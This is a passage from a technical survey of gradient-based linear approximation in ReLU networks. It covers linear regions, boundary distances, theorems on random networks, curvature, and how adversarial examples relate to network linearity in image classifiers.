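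The model's assumption of independent jumps fails in deep networks. In a 24-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues found that the gradient resembled white noise, with almost no relation between one input and the next. They showed that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs halves with each additional layer. Once the slope is no longer correlated with its starting value, the slopes along the way average out to roughly zero. The output then changes far less than the gradient predicts, so the relative error levels off near 100%. Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, lost this correlation much more slowly. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to weaken during training.

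### The distance to the nearest boundary

Inside a region, each unit's weighted sum zⱼ is a linear function of the input, so it would reach zero at a distance of |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖. The smallest of these distances over all the units is the distance to the nearest boundary. Croce and colleagues and Lee and colleagues independently derived this formula. It has the same form as the first-order estimate of the distance to a decision boundary, but here it is exact because every zⱼ stays linear up to the nearest boundary.

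The computationally demanding step is finding the gradient of every unit. Lee and colleagues avoid a separate backward pass for each unit by freezing all the units in their current states, which makes the network linear. They then run this linear network on an input of zeros and on inputs with a single 1, and subtract the zero-input result from each of the others to get the gradients. A network with D input features needs D + 1 runs, which can all be done in parallel.

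They applied the method to a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each of the 10,000 test images, they measured the radius of the largest ball around the image that fitted inside one region. They also trained networks with a penalty that pushes each unit's weighted sum away from zero and shrinks its gradient.

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Regions containing the 10,000 images |
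|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.1070 | 9,986 |
| With stronger weight on keeping sums away from zero | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

After standard training, every test image was in its own region. The radius of 0.0006 applies to the worst direction, which may change many pixels at once. For changes to a single pixel, the median safe distance was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one grey level is 0.0039. Changing any one pixel of a typical image by one grey level therefore doesn't cross a boundary, but changing some pixels by two levels does.

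Larger networks tend to have closer boundaries. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in 2019 that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of regions along a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. Zhu, Lin and Tang (2020), in *Bounding the Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks*, contrast this growth with the trivial upper bound for the whole input space, which doubles with each extra neuron. But a closer boundary need not mean a larger error, because the gradient may jump by less at each boundary in a wider network.

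Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, explain what determines the density of boundaries near the data. They add a little random noise to each unit's bias, the constant in its weighted sum, and compute the average density. Each unit contributes in proportion to the length of its gradient and to the chance that the noise puts its boundary at the input. A unit contributes nothing if inactive later units block every path from it to the output. This density helps compare networks, but it leaves out how much the slope changes at each boundary, so it does not determine the error of a linear prediction.

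Training also moves the boundaries. Zhu and colleagues trained small networks to tell zeros from fours in MNIST images reduced to 6 by 6 pixels, and the boundaries tended to move away from the training images. Even so, by their upper bounds, the areas around training images tended to contain more regions than areas around arbitrary points. Humayun and colleagues trained for much longer and saw the density of boundaries around the data fall, rise and fall again. During the final fall, boundaries moved away from the training images and gathered near the decision boundary. The first-order approximation should then hold further around a training image, but a path from there to another class would cross many closely spaced boundaries. This may not apply to networks with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales values inside the network. When Humayun and colleagues used it, they did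 not find the late gains in accuracy or robustness that otherwise accompany the migration.

For many explanations, it matters whether the approximation stays exact up to the point where the predicted class changes. Croce and colleagues checked how often the decision boundary was provably closer than the nearest region boundary. In normally trained networks this was true for at most 1.12% of test images, and in most of their networks for well under 1%. When they added a penalty for having either boundary close by, the figure rose to 99.97% for a network with one hidden layer that classified German traffic signs, and the test error fell from 12.3% to 11.2%. With the same penalty, however, the figure never exceeded 0.2% on MNIST or 0.09% in convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

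### Are adversarial examples a sign of linearity?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause misclassification) because they behave too much like linear models. In a linear model with n features and weights of average size m, changing every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, because all the small changes push the score the same way. With n = 150,528, m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the score rises by about 10.5.

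Goodfellow and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes each pixel by ε in the direction that should raise the training loss, according to the gradient. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. (A maxout unit returns the largest of several weighted sums, so these networks are also made of linear pieces.) The researchers took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence for their explanation. Two years later, in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) described that explanation as "currently generally accepted".

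Sotoudeh and Thakur took the explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region. To test this, they drew a line from each image to an FGSM version that the network classified differently, and used ExactLine to count the linear pieces per unit of distance. For comparison, they did the same for random changes of the same size.

The adversarial lines crossed many regions. In one example, where the network's answer changed from "bird" to "cat", the line in the FGSM direction crossed 213 regions per unit of distance, compared with 129 in a random direction. The median ratio of FGSM to random density was 1.78 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 1.36 for MNIST. The ratio was at least 1.60 for three-quarters of the CIFAR-10 images, but about a quarter of the MNIST images had no more boundaries in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

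The assumption of a single region is therefore false for these networks. An FGSM step with ε = 0.25 on an MNIST image has a length of up to 7, more than ten thousand times the median radius that Lee and colleagues measured in a different MNIST network. Goodfellow and colleagues had plotted a maxout network's logits as ε varied and described them as "conspicuously piecewise linear". Their argument doesn't require a single region, only a slope in the chosen direction that stays high enough for the small changes to keep adding up.

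Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the assumption of a single region was stronger than necessary, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average difference was more than 250%. They concluded that the first-order approximation is poor in these parts of the input space, and they took this as further evidence against the linear explanation.

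They also compared normally trained networks with networks trained to resist adversarial examples by one of two methods. DiffAI uses provable limits on how far a network's outputs can move, and PGD training uses adversarial examples found by repeated gradient steps. The table shows the median ratio of pieces in the normal networks to pieces in the resistant ones over the same distance.

| Data and direction | Normal compared with DiffAI | Normal compared with PGD |
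|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM | 3.05 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, random | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 3.37 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 3.43 | 1.51 |

DiffAI networks had far fewer boundaries on both datasets. PGD training reduced the number of boundaries on CIFAR-10 but increased it on MNIST, so resistance to attack does not always come with fewer regions. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robust training removes regions as a side effect, or something else causes both.

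### From a changed gradient to a wrong prediction

The 250% figure describes the whole gradient vector, but the remainder depends only on how the gradient's component along the step changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gradient can change in 3,071 directions perpendicular to the step without affecting the prediction for that step.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the average gradient along an FGSM step differs from the starting gradient by a vector 2.5 times as long as the starting gradient. Suppose also that the entries of the starting gradient roughly follow a normal distribution. The relative error could then take very different values:

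- If the difference is perpendicular to the step, the relative error is zero.
- If it points in a random direction, the relative error is typically about 6%, because a random vector in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given step.
- If the average gradient has nothing in common with the starting one, the relative error is about 100%, because the slope that the prediction relied on has disappeared.
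- If the difference points directly against the step, the relative error is about 310%, and the output moves the wrong way.

So when the gradient changes by 250%, the prediction can still be good, or it can be useless or have the wrong sign. There is some reason to expect an error worse than 6% for FGSM, because it picks a direction in which the slope is unusually steep at the starting point, and the slope is likely to be less extreme further along. But the attacks that Sotoudeh and Thakur examined all changed the class, which would be surprising if the initial slope had disappeared at once.

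Lee and colleagues compared gradients and outputs more directly. They took 1,024 photographs of everyday objects and used their genetic algorithm to change the gradient of a ResNet-18 classifier as much as possible, while changing each pixel by at most 8/256 of its range. The label changed for only 42 of the photographs with the standard network, and for 40 with a network trained to have more stable gradients. Visualisations of the standard network's gradients before and after the search looked quite different. An explanation can therefore change a great deal while the classification it is meant to explain stays the same. The experiment does not give the error of the linear prediction, because a logit can also change a great deal without another class overtaking it.

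An unchanged gradient doesn't guarantee an accurate approximation either, once the step leaves the region. In the loan example, the gradient of the score is constant and exactly right for the first 3⅓ years, then useless after a single boundary. Measuring the output at the far end of the step distinguishes this case from one where hundreds of small jumps in the gradient cancel out, which counting boundaries cannot do. It takes only one more run of the network.

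## Wide random networks: why many small kinks can average out

A network with thousands of region boundaries close to an input can still be almost linear there, because many small jumps in the gradient can cancel. Several groups have proved this for wide networks with random weights, which networks usually have before training. For one hidden layer, a short calculation gives the size of the error.

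### The error for one hidden layer

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study a network with k hidden units and no biases:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x)

Each output weight aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector wᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. We can set its variance to 1, because the relative error doesn't depend on the scale of the weights.

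When the step δ is orthogonal to x, the weighted sum wᵢ·x and its change wᵢ·δ are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations ‖x‖ and ‖δ‖. A unit that stays on or stays off adds nothing to the remainder, because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A unit that switches adds aᵢ/√k times |wᵢ·(x + δ)|, the distance by which its weighted sum has passed zero.

For a short step, the average squared size of this overshoot follows in three stages:

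1. Near zero, the probability density of wᵢ·x is 1/(‖x‖√(2π)).
2. If the weighted sum changes by an amount of size c, the unit switches only if the sum started within c of zero on the correct side. The overshoot is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and c, so its mean square, counting non-switching units as zero, is c³/(3‖x‖√(2π)).
3. The average of c³ is 4‖δ‖³/√(2π), which gives 2‖δ‖³/(3π‖x‖).

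The gradient predicts a change of wᵢ·δ for each unit that is on and zero for the others. Half the units are on, so the mean squared prediction per unit is ‖δ‖²/2.

The signs aᵢ are random, so products of different units' contributions average to zero and the mean squares simply add. The factor 1/√k then cancels the number of units. Dividing the typical remainder by the typical prediction, both measured as root mean squares, gives

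relative error ≈ √(4‖δ‖/(3π‖x‖)) ≈ 0.65 √(‖δ‖/‖x‖)

This is the t^1.5 law for the remainder, with its constant included. The result does not depend on the number of units, because doubling the width doubles the number of kinks but makes each kink smaller by a factor of √2.

The table gives exact values for a network with 10,000 hidden units. The last column is for the case where every output weight is +1, so all the jumps in slope have the same sign.

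| Step as a share of the input's length | Units that switch, on average | Typical relative error, random signs | Typical relative error, same sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 32 | 6.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 317 | 21% | 282% |
| 100% | 2,500 | 60% | 2,340% |

The two networks have the same number of kinks, equally close to the input. After 317 units have switched, the gradient is still a fair guide in the network with random signs but useless in the one with equal signs. It would be even worse in a wider network with equal signs.

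With random signs, the relative error grows as the square root of the distance, whereas in smooth models it grows in proportion to the distance. Tightening the tolerance from 10% to 1% therefore shrinks the reliable radius from 2.4% of the input's length to 0.024%.

The square-root law describes a typical direction, and the error is smaller in two special directions. One is the direction of the input. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any weighted sum, so the first-order approximation has no error along this direction until the step reaches the origin. The gradient therefore predicts exactly how the output changes when the whole input is scaled down to zero, however deep the network is.

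The other special direction is the gradient, along which the predicted change is much larger than in a typical direction but the random part of the remainder is not. The remaining error is systematic, because some of the units that produced the steep slope switch off. For a very wide network with many input features, the predicted change is too large by a fraction of about ‖δ‖/(π‖x‖), which is 0.3% for a step 1% as long as the input and 3.2% for a step 10% as long.

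### Theorems about a single gradient step

Most of the theory on this subject comes from research on adversarial examples. The question there is whether a short step can change the sign of a random network's output, which represents the predicted class.

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first result of this kind, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For an input x with d features and most choices of weights, a path of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, reverses the sign of the network's output. The path follows the gradient, recomputing it at every point. Their proof shows that the gradient stays large throughout a ball around x, so the output keeps moving toward the opposite sign. The proof does not require the gradient at x to remain accurate along the path.

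Bubeck and colleagues proved that, in networks with a single hidden layer, one step along the starting gradient is enough to reverse the sign of the output. They scale the problem so that an input with d values has length √d, and the output and its gradient are both of order 1. A step of order 1 should then reverse the sign, and the gradient hardly changes over any step much shorter than √d. For an image with 784 pixels, a step of length 1 is 3.6% of the input's length, and the formula for the gradient's direction gives an error of about 1%. For a colour photograph with 150,528 values, the step is 0.26% of the length and the error is below 0.1%.

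For smooth activation functions, Bubeck and colleagues could rely on the Hessian, whose norm is only about 1/√d, but for ReLU they had to bound the number of units that switch.

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extends the single-step result to several hidden layers. It proves that, for any fixed nonzero input x, a step along the gradient reverses the sign of the network's output with high probability, provided the number of layers is fixed and the layers are wide enough. The step's length is at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, where the constant depends on the depth and the chosen probability of failure.

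Their proof starts from an inequality that needs no second derivatives:

|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ · max ‖∇f(x + v) − ∇f(x)‖

The left side is the size of the remainder, and the maximum is over all v no longer than δ. Bartlett and colleagues show that the output at x is not too large, the gradient there is not too short, and the gradient changes by much less than its own length within a ball around x. A step along the gradient therefore changes the output almost as the first-order approximation predicts, and the ball is large enough to contain a step that reverses the output's sign.

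The hard part is to bound the change in the gradient, because a switch in an early layer affects all the later ones. Bartlett and colleagues separate the layers by changing the units' states one layer at a time. With two hidden layers, the gradient at x is W₃Σ₂W₂Σ₁W₁, where Σ₁ and Σ₂ record which units are on. If the states at another point are Σ₁′ and Σ₂′, the difference between the two gradients is

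W₃(Σ₂ − Σ₂′)W₂Σ₁′W₁ + W₃Σ₂W₂(Σ₁ − Σ₁′)W₁

Each term involves the switches in only one layer. Its size depends on how many units in that layer switch, how strongly the earlier layers pass on the step, and how sensitive the output is to that layer.

The bound has to hold at every point in the ball at once. The proof establishes it on a fine grid of points and then extends it to the gaps between them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. A narrow layer reduces that number. After a layer of 100 units, the image of the ball has at most 100 dimensions, however wide the later layers are, so the proof can use a much smaller grid from there on. However, a narrow layer can also shrink the guaranteed ball, because its radius is proportional to the square root of the smallest width in the network, counting the input.

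Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, later showed that the argument requires near-linearity only along the gradient's direction, not throughout a ball. Proving this weaker condition let them cover arbitrarily wide layers and a broad class of activation functions.

A nearby change in the sign of a network's output is not by itself evidence that the network is nearly linear. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist in random convolutional ReLU networks of constant depth and any width. The proof uses the fact that any set containing a substantial share of rotations comes close to nearly all the others. Such arguments show that a point with the opposite sign is nearby, but, as Montanari and Wu point out, they don't explain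 why following the gradient leads to it so easily.

### How wide a network has to be

The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that every layer, including the input, has at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. Even with C = 1, a network with two hidden layers and equal widths would need about 10^1,890 units in each layer. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow without limit, so it gives no error bound for any network anyone could build.

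The sign change appears at much smaller sizes. Bubeck and colleagues searched along the gradient in random networks with one to six hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the sign changed in every trial once the input dimension and the width were both above 50. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but needed larger dimensions and widths. The huge exponent therefore probably comes from the method of proof. The experiments recorded the gradient's length and the steps that reversed the sign, but not the remainder.

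### What depth does to the gradient

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the sign-change result needs some limit on depth. If a random network has at least d³ hidden layers of suitable width, its output is almost the same for all inputs of a given length, so moving from one such input to another cannot reverse its sign. This happens because random ReLU layers make different inputs more alike. In very wide layers, the cosine of the angle between two initially orthogonal inputs rises from 0 to 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three.

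Balduzzi and colleagues found that the correlation between gradients halves with each layer, which they call shattering. This is compatible with the theorem for fixed depth because the two results concern inputs at different distances from each other. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through units that are on, and each path contributes the product of its weights. With random weights, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so only the paths whose units are on for both inputs make the two gradients alike. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half the units in each layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, so each layer halves the share of common paths.

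Two nearby inputs share far more paths. If θ is the angle between them, a unit that is on for one is also on for the other with probability 1 − θ/π. For a step orthogonal to the input and 10% of its length, this probability is 97%. In a very wide network without biases or normalisation, the angle only shrinks from layer to layer, so the correlation between the gradients is at least 0.72 after ten layers and 0.46 after 24. Depth therefore shortens the distance over which the gradient is useful, but it doesn't make the gradient useless immediately.

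The architecture affects how quickly this happens. Batch normalisation keeps the inputs from becoming more alike, so Balduzzi and colleagues' assumption of one quarter holds well on average with it, but less well without it. In networks with skip connections, the correlation for typical pairs of inputs falls as (3/4)^L over L layers without batch normalisation, but only as 1/√L with it. Scaling down the layers' contributions to the sum as well slows the fall further. At 100 layers, their formula gives a correlation of about 0.1 without scaling and 0.7 when each contribution is multiplied by 0.1. They found the same contrast between plain and skip-connection networks in untrained convolutional networks with CIFAR-10 images as inputs.

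### Whether trained networks stay nearly linear

The calculation for one hidden layer depends on random signs, and training can remove that randomness. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear.

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove that a single gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d still reverses the sign of the network's output after lazy training, in which the weights hardly move. They consider one hidden layer of m units and assume that training moves each unit's weight vector by at most a constant divided by √m. This movement is small enough that the gradient behaves nearly as it did before training. Patel and Montúfar prove a related result for networks of this kind, that if the weights stay close to their starting values, the density of region boundaries near the data does too.

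The proof by Wang and colleagues requires a width between d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24), up to constants, where d is the number of input features. If those constants are 1, no nontrivial width satisfies both limits until d reaches about 3 million. Their experiments also suggest that lazy training, in which the weights stay close to their initial values, matters to the result, because the networks became more robust as the weights were allowed to move further.

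Few measurements exist for ordinary trained networks, and their results are mixed. In *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, Özkan and Hirsch (2026) counted every switch on straight lines between pairs of cases in a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Before training, their formula for random networks predicted the counts well. For example, it predicted 71.0 switches between a malignant and a benign case, and the measured count was 70.6. Training a network with two hidden layers of 64 units lowered the count by 24% between malignant cases and by 23% between benign cases, but raised it by 19% between a malignant and a benign case.

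These changes are moderate, and almost every switch bent the output. But the study did not measure the size or direction of the bends, and the table above shows how much direction matters.

*Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that training makes a network more linear. The paper uses a network with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST, and measures how far one can move before the cosine between the true output vector and its first-order approximation falls below 0.95. This distance was 0.2 to 0.4 before training. After training, it was about 0.4 in the directions to which the network was most sensitive and 1.2 in the least sensitive ones.

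The test is lenient, however, because both vectors include the output at the starting point. Suppose that output has length 10, and the gradient predicts a change of 1 at right angles to it, but the true change is 3 in that same direction. The error is 200% of the predicted change, but the cosine is 0.98. An insensitive direction can pass this test over a long distance even if the gradient predicts the change badly, so the result for the most sensitive directions is better evidence.

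The 250% average change in the gradient that Sotoudeh and Thakur measured along adversarial steps is much harder to reconcile with near-linearity. In the random network with one hidden layer, the gradient typically changes by 25% over a step of 10% of the input's length. The typical change never exceeds 141% at any distance, because that is the difference between two unrelated gradients of equal length. An average change of 250% means that the gradients further along were also longer, on average at least one and a half times as long as the first. Random switching at a fixed scale does not produce this growth, so the random-weight model does not describe those trained networks.

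*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that a network can lose its near-linearity while being trained on adversarial examples made with FGSM. At first, attacks that recomputed the gradient at every step raised the loss at most 5% more than FGSM did, as expected if the starting gradient remained a good guide. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the network suddenly lost its resistance to these multi-step attacks, and gradients at different points within the permitted range of changes became nearly orthogonal.

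The same collapse occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer. The researchers traced it to one filter, a small set of weights that the network applies across the whole image. Setting that filter to zero raised the average alignment between gradients from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse. This one filter accounted for most of the nonlinearity, whereas no single unit matters much in a wide random network.

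## Direction and chance: how likely a large output change is at a given distance

In wide random networks, a short step can reverse the sign of the output even though the gradient predicts the change well. The probability of a large output change is therefore distinct from the probability that the prediction is wrong, and both depend on the step's direction as well as its length.

### A large change and a large remainder

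The table compares two functions of one variable, for a step from 0 to 1.

| Function | Predicted change | True change | Remainder | Greatest slope | Greatest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01 sin(1000x) | 10 | 0.008 | −9.99 | 10 | 10,000 |

The steep line's output changes a lot, but its first-order approximation is exact at every distance. The sine wave stays within 0.01 of zero, yet its gradient at 0 predicts a change of 10.

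The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs. It limits the function's slope, and therefore how much the output can change over a given distance. A limit H on the curvature bounds the remainder by H‖δ‖²/2, as shown earlier. The Lipschitz constant also bounds the remainder, because the true and predicted changes are each at most L‖δ‖ and so differ by at most 2L‖δ‖. But this bound shrinks only in proportion to the step, so it does not guarantee that the relative error becomes small for small steps.

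Neither limit is easy to find for a network. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, prove that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, and they note that existing estimates can be far too high. Controlling the slope makes the curvature easier to bound. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most one, the curvature limit for the whole network is the sum of the layers' limits.

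Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study what can be learned from a model's gradient at one input about its outputs at others. They call an explanation informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of functions that the model could be, where complexity means the ability to fit random labels. If we know only that the model is differentiable and lies within some small distance of a linear function, its gradient at one input is not informative. Their proof takes the candidate function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny region around that input, so that its gradient there matches the model's. The region can be small enough that the function's values at the sampled inputs don't change, so knowing the gradient doesn't reduce the set's ability to fit random labels. Gradients are informative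 when the model's slope and curvature are both known to be low.

### What a random step does

Suppose that we take a step of length r in a direction u that is equally likely to point anywhere in d dimensions. The gradient predicts a change of r∇f·u, which is r‖∇f‖ times the component of u along the gradient. The squares of the d components of u add up to one, and by symmetry each averages 1/d. The predicted change therefore averages zero and has a standard deviation of

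r‖∇f‖/√d

For a step of length r along the gradient, the predicted change is r‖∇f‖. In d dimensions, a random step has to be √d times as long to produce a typical change of the same size.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. The table uses an assumed gradient length of 5 and the normal distribution, which is a close approximation in so many dimensions. The last column gives the chance that the output rises or falls by more than 1.

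| Length of step | Change along the gradient | Typical change in a random direction | Chance of a change above 1 in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.018 | negligible |
| 1 | 5 | 0.09 | less than 1 in 10²⁷ |
| 5 | 25 | 0.45 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 0.90 | 27% |

The chance of a large output change rises steeply with distance. The threshold is 11 standard deviations away at a length of 1, but only 1.1 at a length of 10.

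The same arithmetic applies to changes that attackers make. Suppose every pixel value moves up or down by 8/255, giving a step of length 1.7. If a coin flip decides each sign, the output typically changes by 0.16. If the signs match those of the gradient, and the gradient's entries roughly follow a normal distribution, the predicted change is 6.9.

### When the quadratic term takes over

These chances assume that the gradient's prediction still holds at a distance of 10. The next term in the expansion is ½r² uᵀ∇²f u. Averaged over random directions, it equals

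r² trace(∇²f)/(2d)

where the trace is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, the curvatures in its d principal directions. This average exceeds the typical linear change once r is greater than 2√d‖∇f‖/|trace|. With the numbers above and a trace of 100, that happens at a distance of 5.5.

How much this affects a given step depends on how the curvature is distributed across directions. The table compares two Hessians, each with a trace of 100.

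| Where the curvature lies | Distance at which it overtakes the linear term, along the gradient | The same distance, for random steps |
|---|---|---|
| Equally in all 3,072 directions | 307 | 5.5 |
| Entirely in the gradient's direction | 0.1 | 5.5 |

In the first case, the function hardly curves in any single direction, so the gradient predicts the effect of a step in its own direction well across the whole range of valid images, whose opposite corners are only 55 apart. But a random step has such a small linear effect that the effect of even this slight curvature overtakes it. The curvature shifts the output the same way whatever the step's direction, raising the chance of a change above 1 from 27% to 76% at a distance of 10, and from 2.7% to nearly 10% at a distance of 5.

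In the second case, a random step lies mostly along directions where the output has little slope or curvature. The gradient therefore predicts the effect of random noise much better than the effect of a step chosen to change the output a lot.

When the trace is zero, the quadratic term averages zero over random directions, but it can still cause errors on individual steps because positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace. The standard deviation of these errors is about r²/(√2 d) times the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

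### Random noise and real classifiers

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) tests the square-root rule on image classifiers by measuring how far a step must go to change the predicted class. The paper searches a random m-dimensional subspace for the shortest step that changes the class. For a linear classifier, that step should be about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest such step in any direction. The paper proves that this still holds, up to constant factors, for a nonlinear classifier whose decision boundary is flat enough.

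They tried subspaces with between 1% and 100% of the input's dimensions, on four combinations of network and dataset. On average, the measured distances were between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. With 1% of the dimensions, the class changed at about 10 times the shortest distance. So noise that is almost entirely random can still be effective if an attacker controls a small part of it. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of random noise and again found good agreement with deep networks.

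These results are about large changes, and they don't show that the gradient predicts the scores accurately. Fawzi and colleagues inferred that decision boundaries are nearly flat, but a function can have flat boundaries and still be far from linear. For example, the logistic function of a weighted sum, σ(w·x), has perfectly flat boundaries, but as we saw, its gradient can understate a change in probability by a factor of more than 30.

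### The largest remainder nearby

To measure the error in the worst direction, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the local linearity measure

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − ∇ℓ(x)·δ|

where ℓ is the classifier's loss and the maximum is over all steps δ that change each pixel value by at most ε. It is the size of the largest remainder in a box around the image.

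The true change in the loss is the predicted change plus the remainder, so for every step in the box

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |∇ℓ(x)·δ| + γ(ε, x)

A network can therefore resist small changes to its input only if its loss has a gentle slope and is close to linear, or if the effects of the slope and the nonlinearity happen to cancel.

Qin and colleagues measured γ during PGD training of a large residual network on CIFAR-10. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 and varied the number of gradient steps used to find each adversarial example.

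| Attack steps during training | Approximate γ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under a strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.4% | 0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A remainder of 10 is very large, since a network that assigns equal probability to each of ten classes has a loss of only 2.3. Training with one or two attack steps made the loss surface too jagged for a short search to find adversarial examples, but a longer search still found them, much as in the FGSM training described earlier.

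The researchers then penalised γ directly. With this as the only penalty and two search steps per image, the model reached 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 0% for ordinary adversarial training with two steps.

Because γ comes from a search, the true maximum may be higher than the measured one. γ is also an absolute error, so a value of 0.1 is excellent if the gradient predicts a change of 5 but useless if it predicts a change of 0.05.

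For a loss, however, a small γ also limits the slope. Qin and colleagues derive one such limit from a quadratic model of the loss, but a simpler argument needs no such model. Because a loss cannot be negative, it can fall by at most ℓ(x), so the fall predicted by the gradient is at most ℓ(x) + γ. The same limit applies to a predicted rise, because the opposite step is also in the box and has a predicted fall of the same size. With a loss of 0.05 and a γ of 0.1, the predicted change is at most 0.15 and the true change is at most 0.25.

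This argument fails for a logit, which has no lower limit. A logit can be steep and perfectly linear, so a small γ would show that the gradient is accurate but not that the output is stable.

### Curvature along the gradient

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, measured how sharply the loss of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 curves in different input directions. They estimated the Hessian of the loss from the difference between gradients at nearby inputs. Unlike the exact Hessian, this estimate captures the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient over distances that matter in practice. Only a few of its 3,072 eigenvalues were large.

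The gradient pointed partly in the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine of the angle between them averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. After the network was trained for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, curvature fell sharply and the cosine rose to 0.90.

The softmax probably accounts for some of this alignment. Singla and colleagues proved that it curves a confident classifier's loss almost entirely along the gradient, even where the logits are linear. This would also explain why the alignment increased after adversarial training, because more of the remaining curvature comes from the softmax as the logits become closer to linear. An explanation of a logit may therefore have a smaller error along the logit's gradient than these measurements of the loss suggest.

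When the gradient aligns with a direction of high positive curvature, the output changes sooner than the gradient predicts. Suppose that the gradient of the loss has length 1 and that the loss must rise by 1 to change the class. The first-order estimate of the shortest step is then 1. If the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 and the cosine between its eigenvector and the gradient is 0.43, a theorem by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues puts the shortest step between 0.50 and 0.61, assuming that the quadratic approximation holds. At a cosine of 0.90, the range is 0.50 to 0.52.

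Their attacks show how much this matters. Each attack could change a pixel value by up to 4/255. One took a single gradient step, and the other recomputed the gradient 20 times. The table shows how often each network still classified the images correctly.

| Network | One step | Twenty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 0.2% |
| After training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 56.9% |

The starting gradient missed many of the changes that would have fooled the original network, but found nearly all of those that would have fooled the retrained one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also reduced curvature directly by penalising changes in the gradient over a short step in the direction of its signs. This raised accuracy under an attack with changes of 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.9% to 81.2%. These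 results are evidence against the linear explanation of adversarial examples if it means that networks are fragile because they are too linear.

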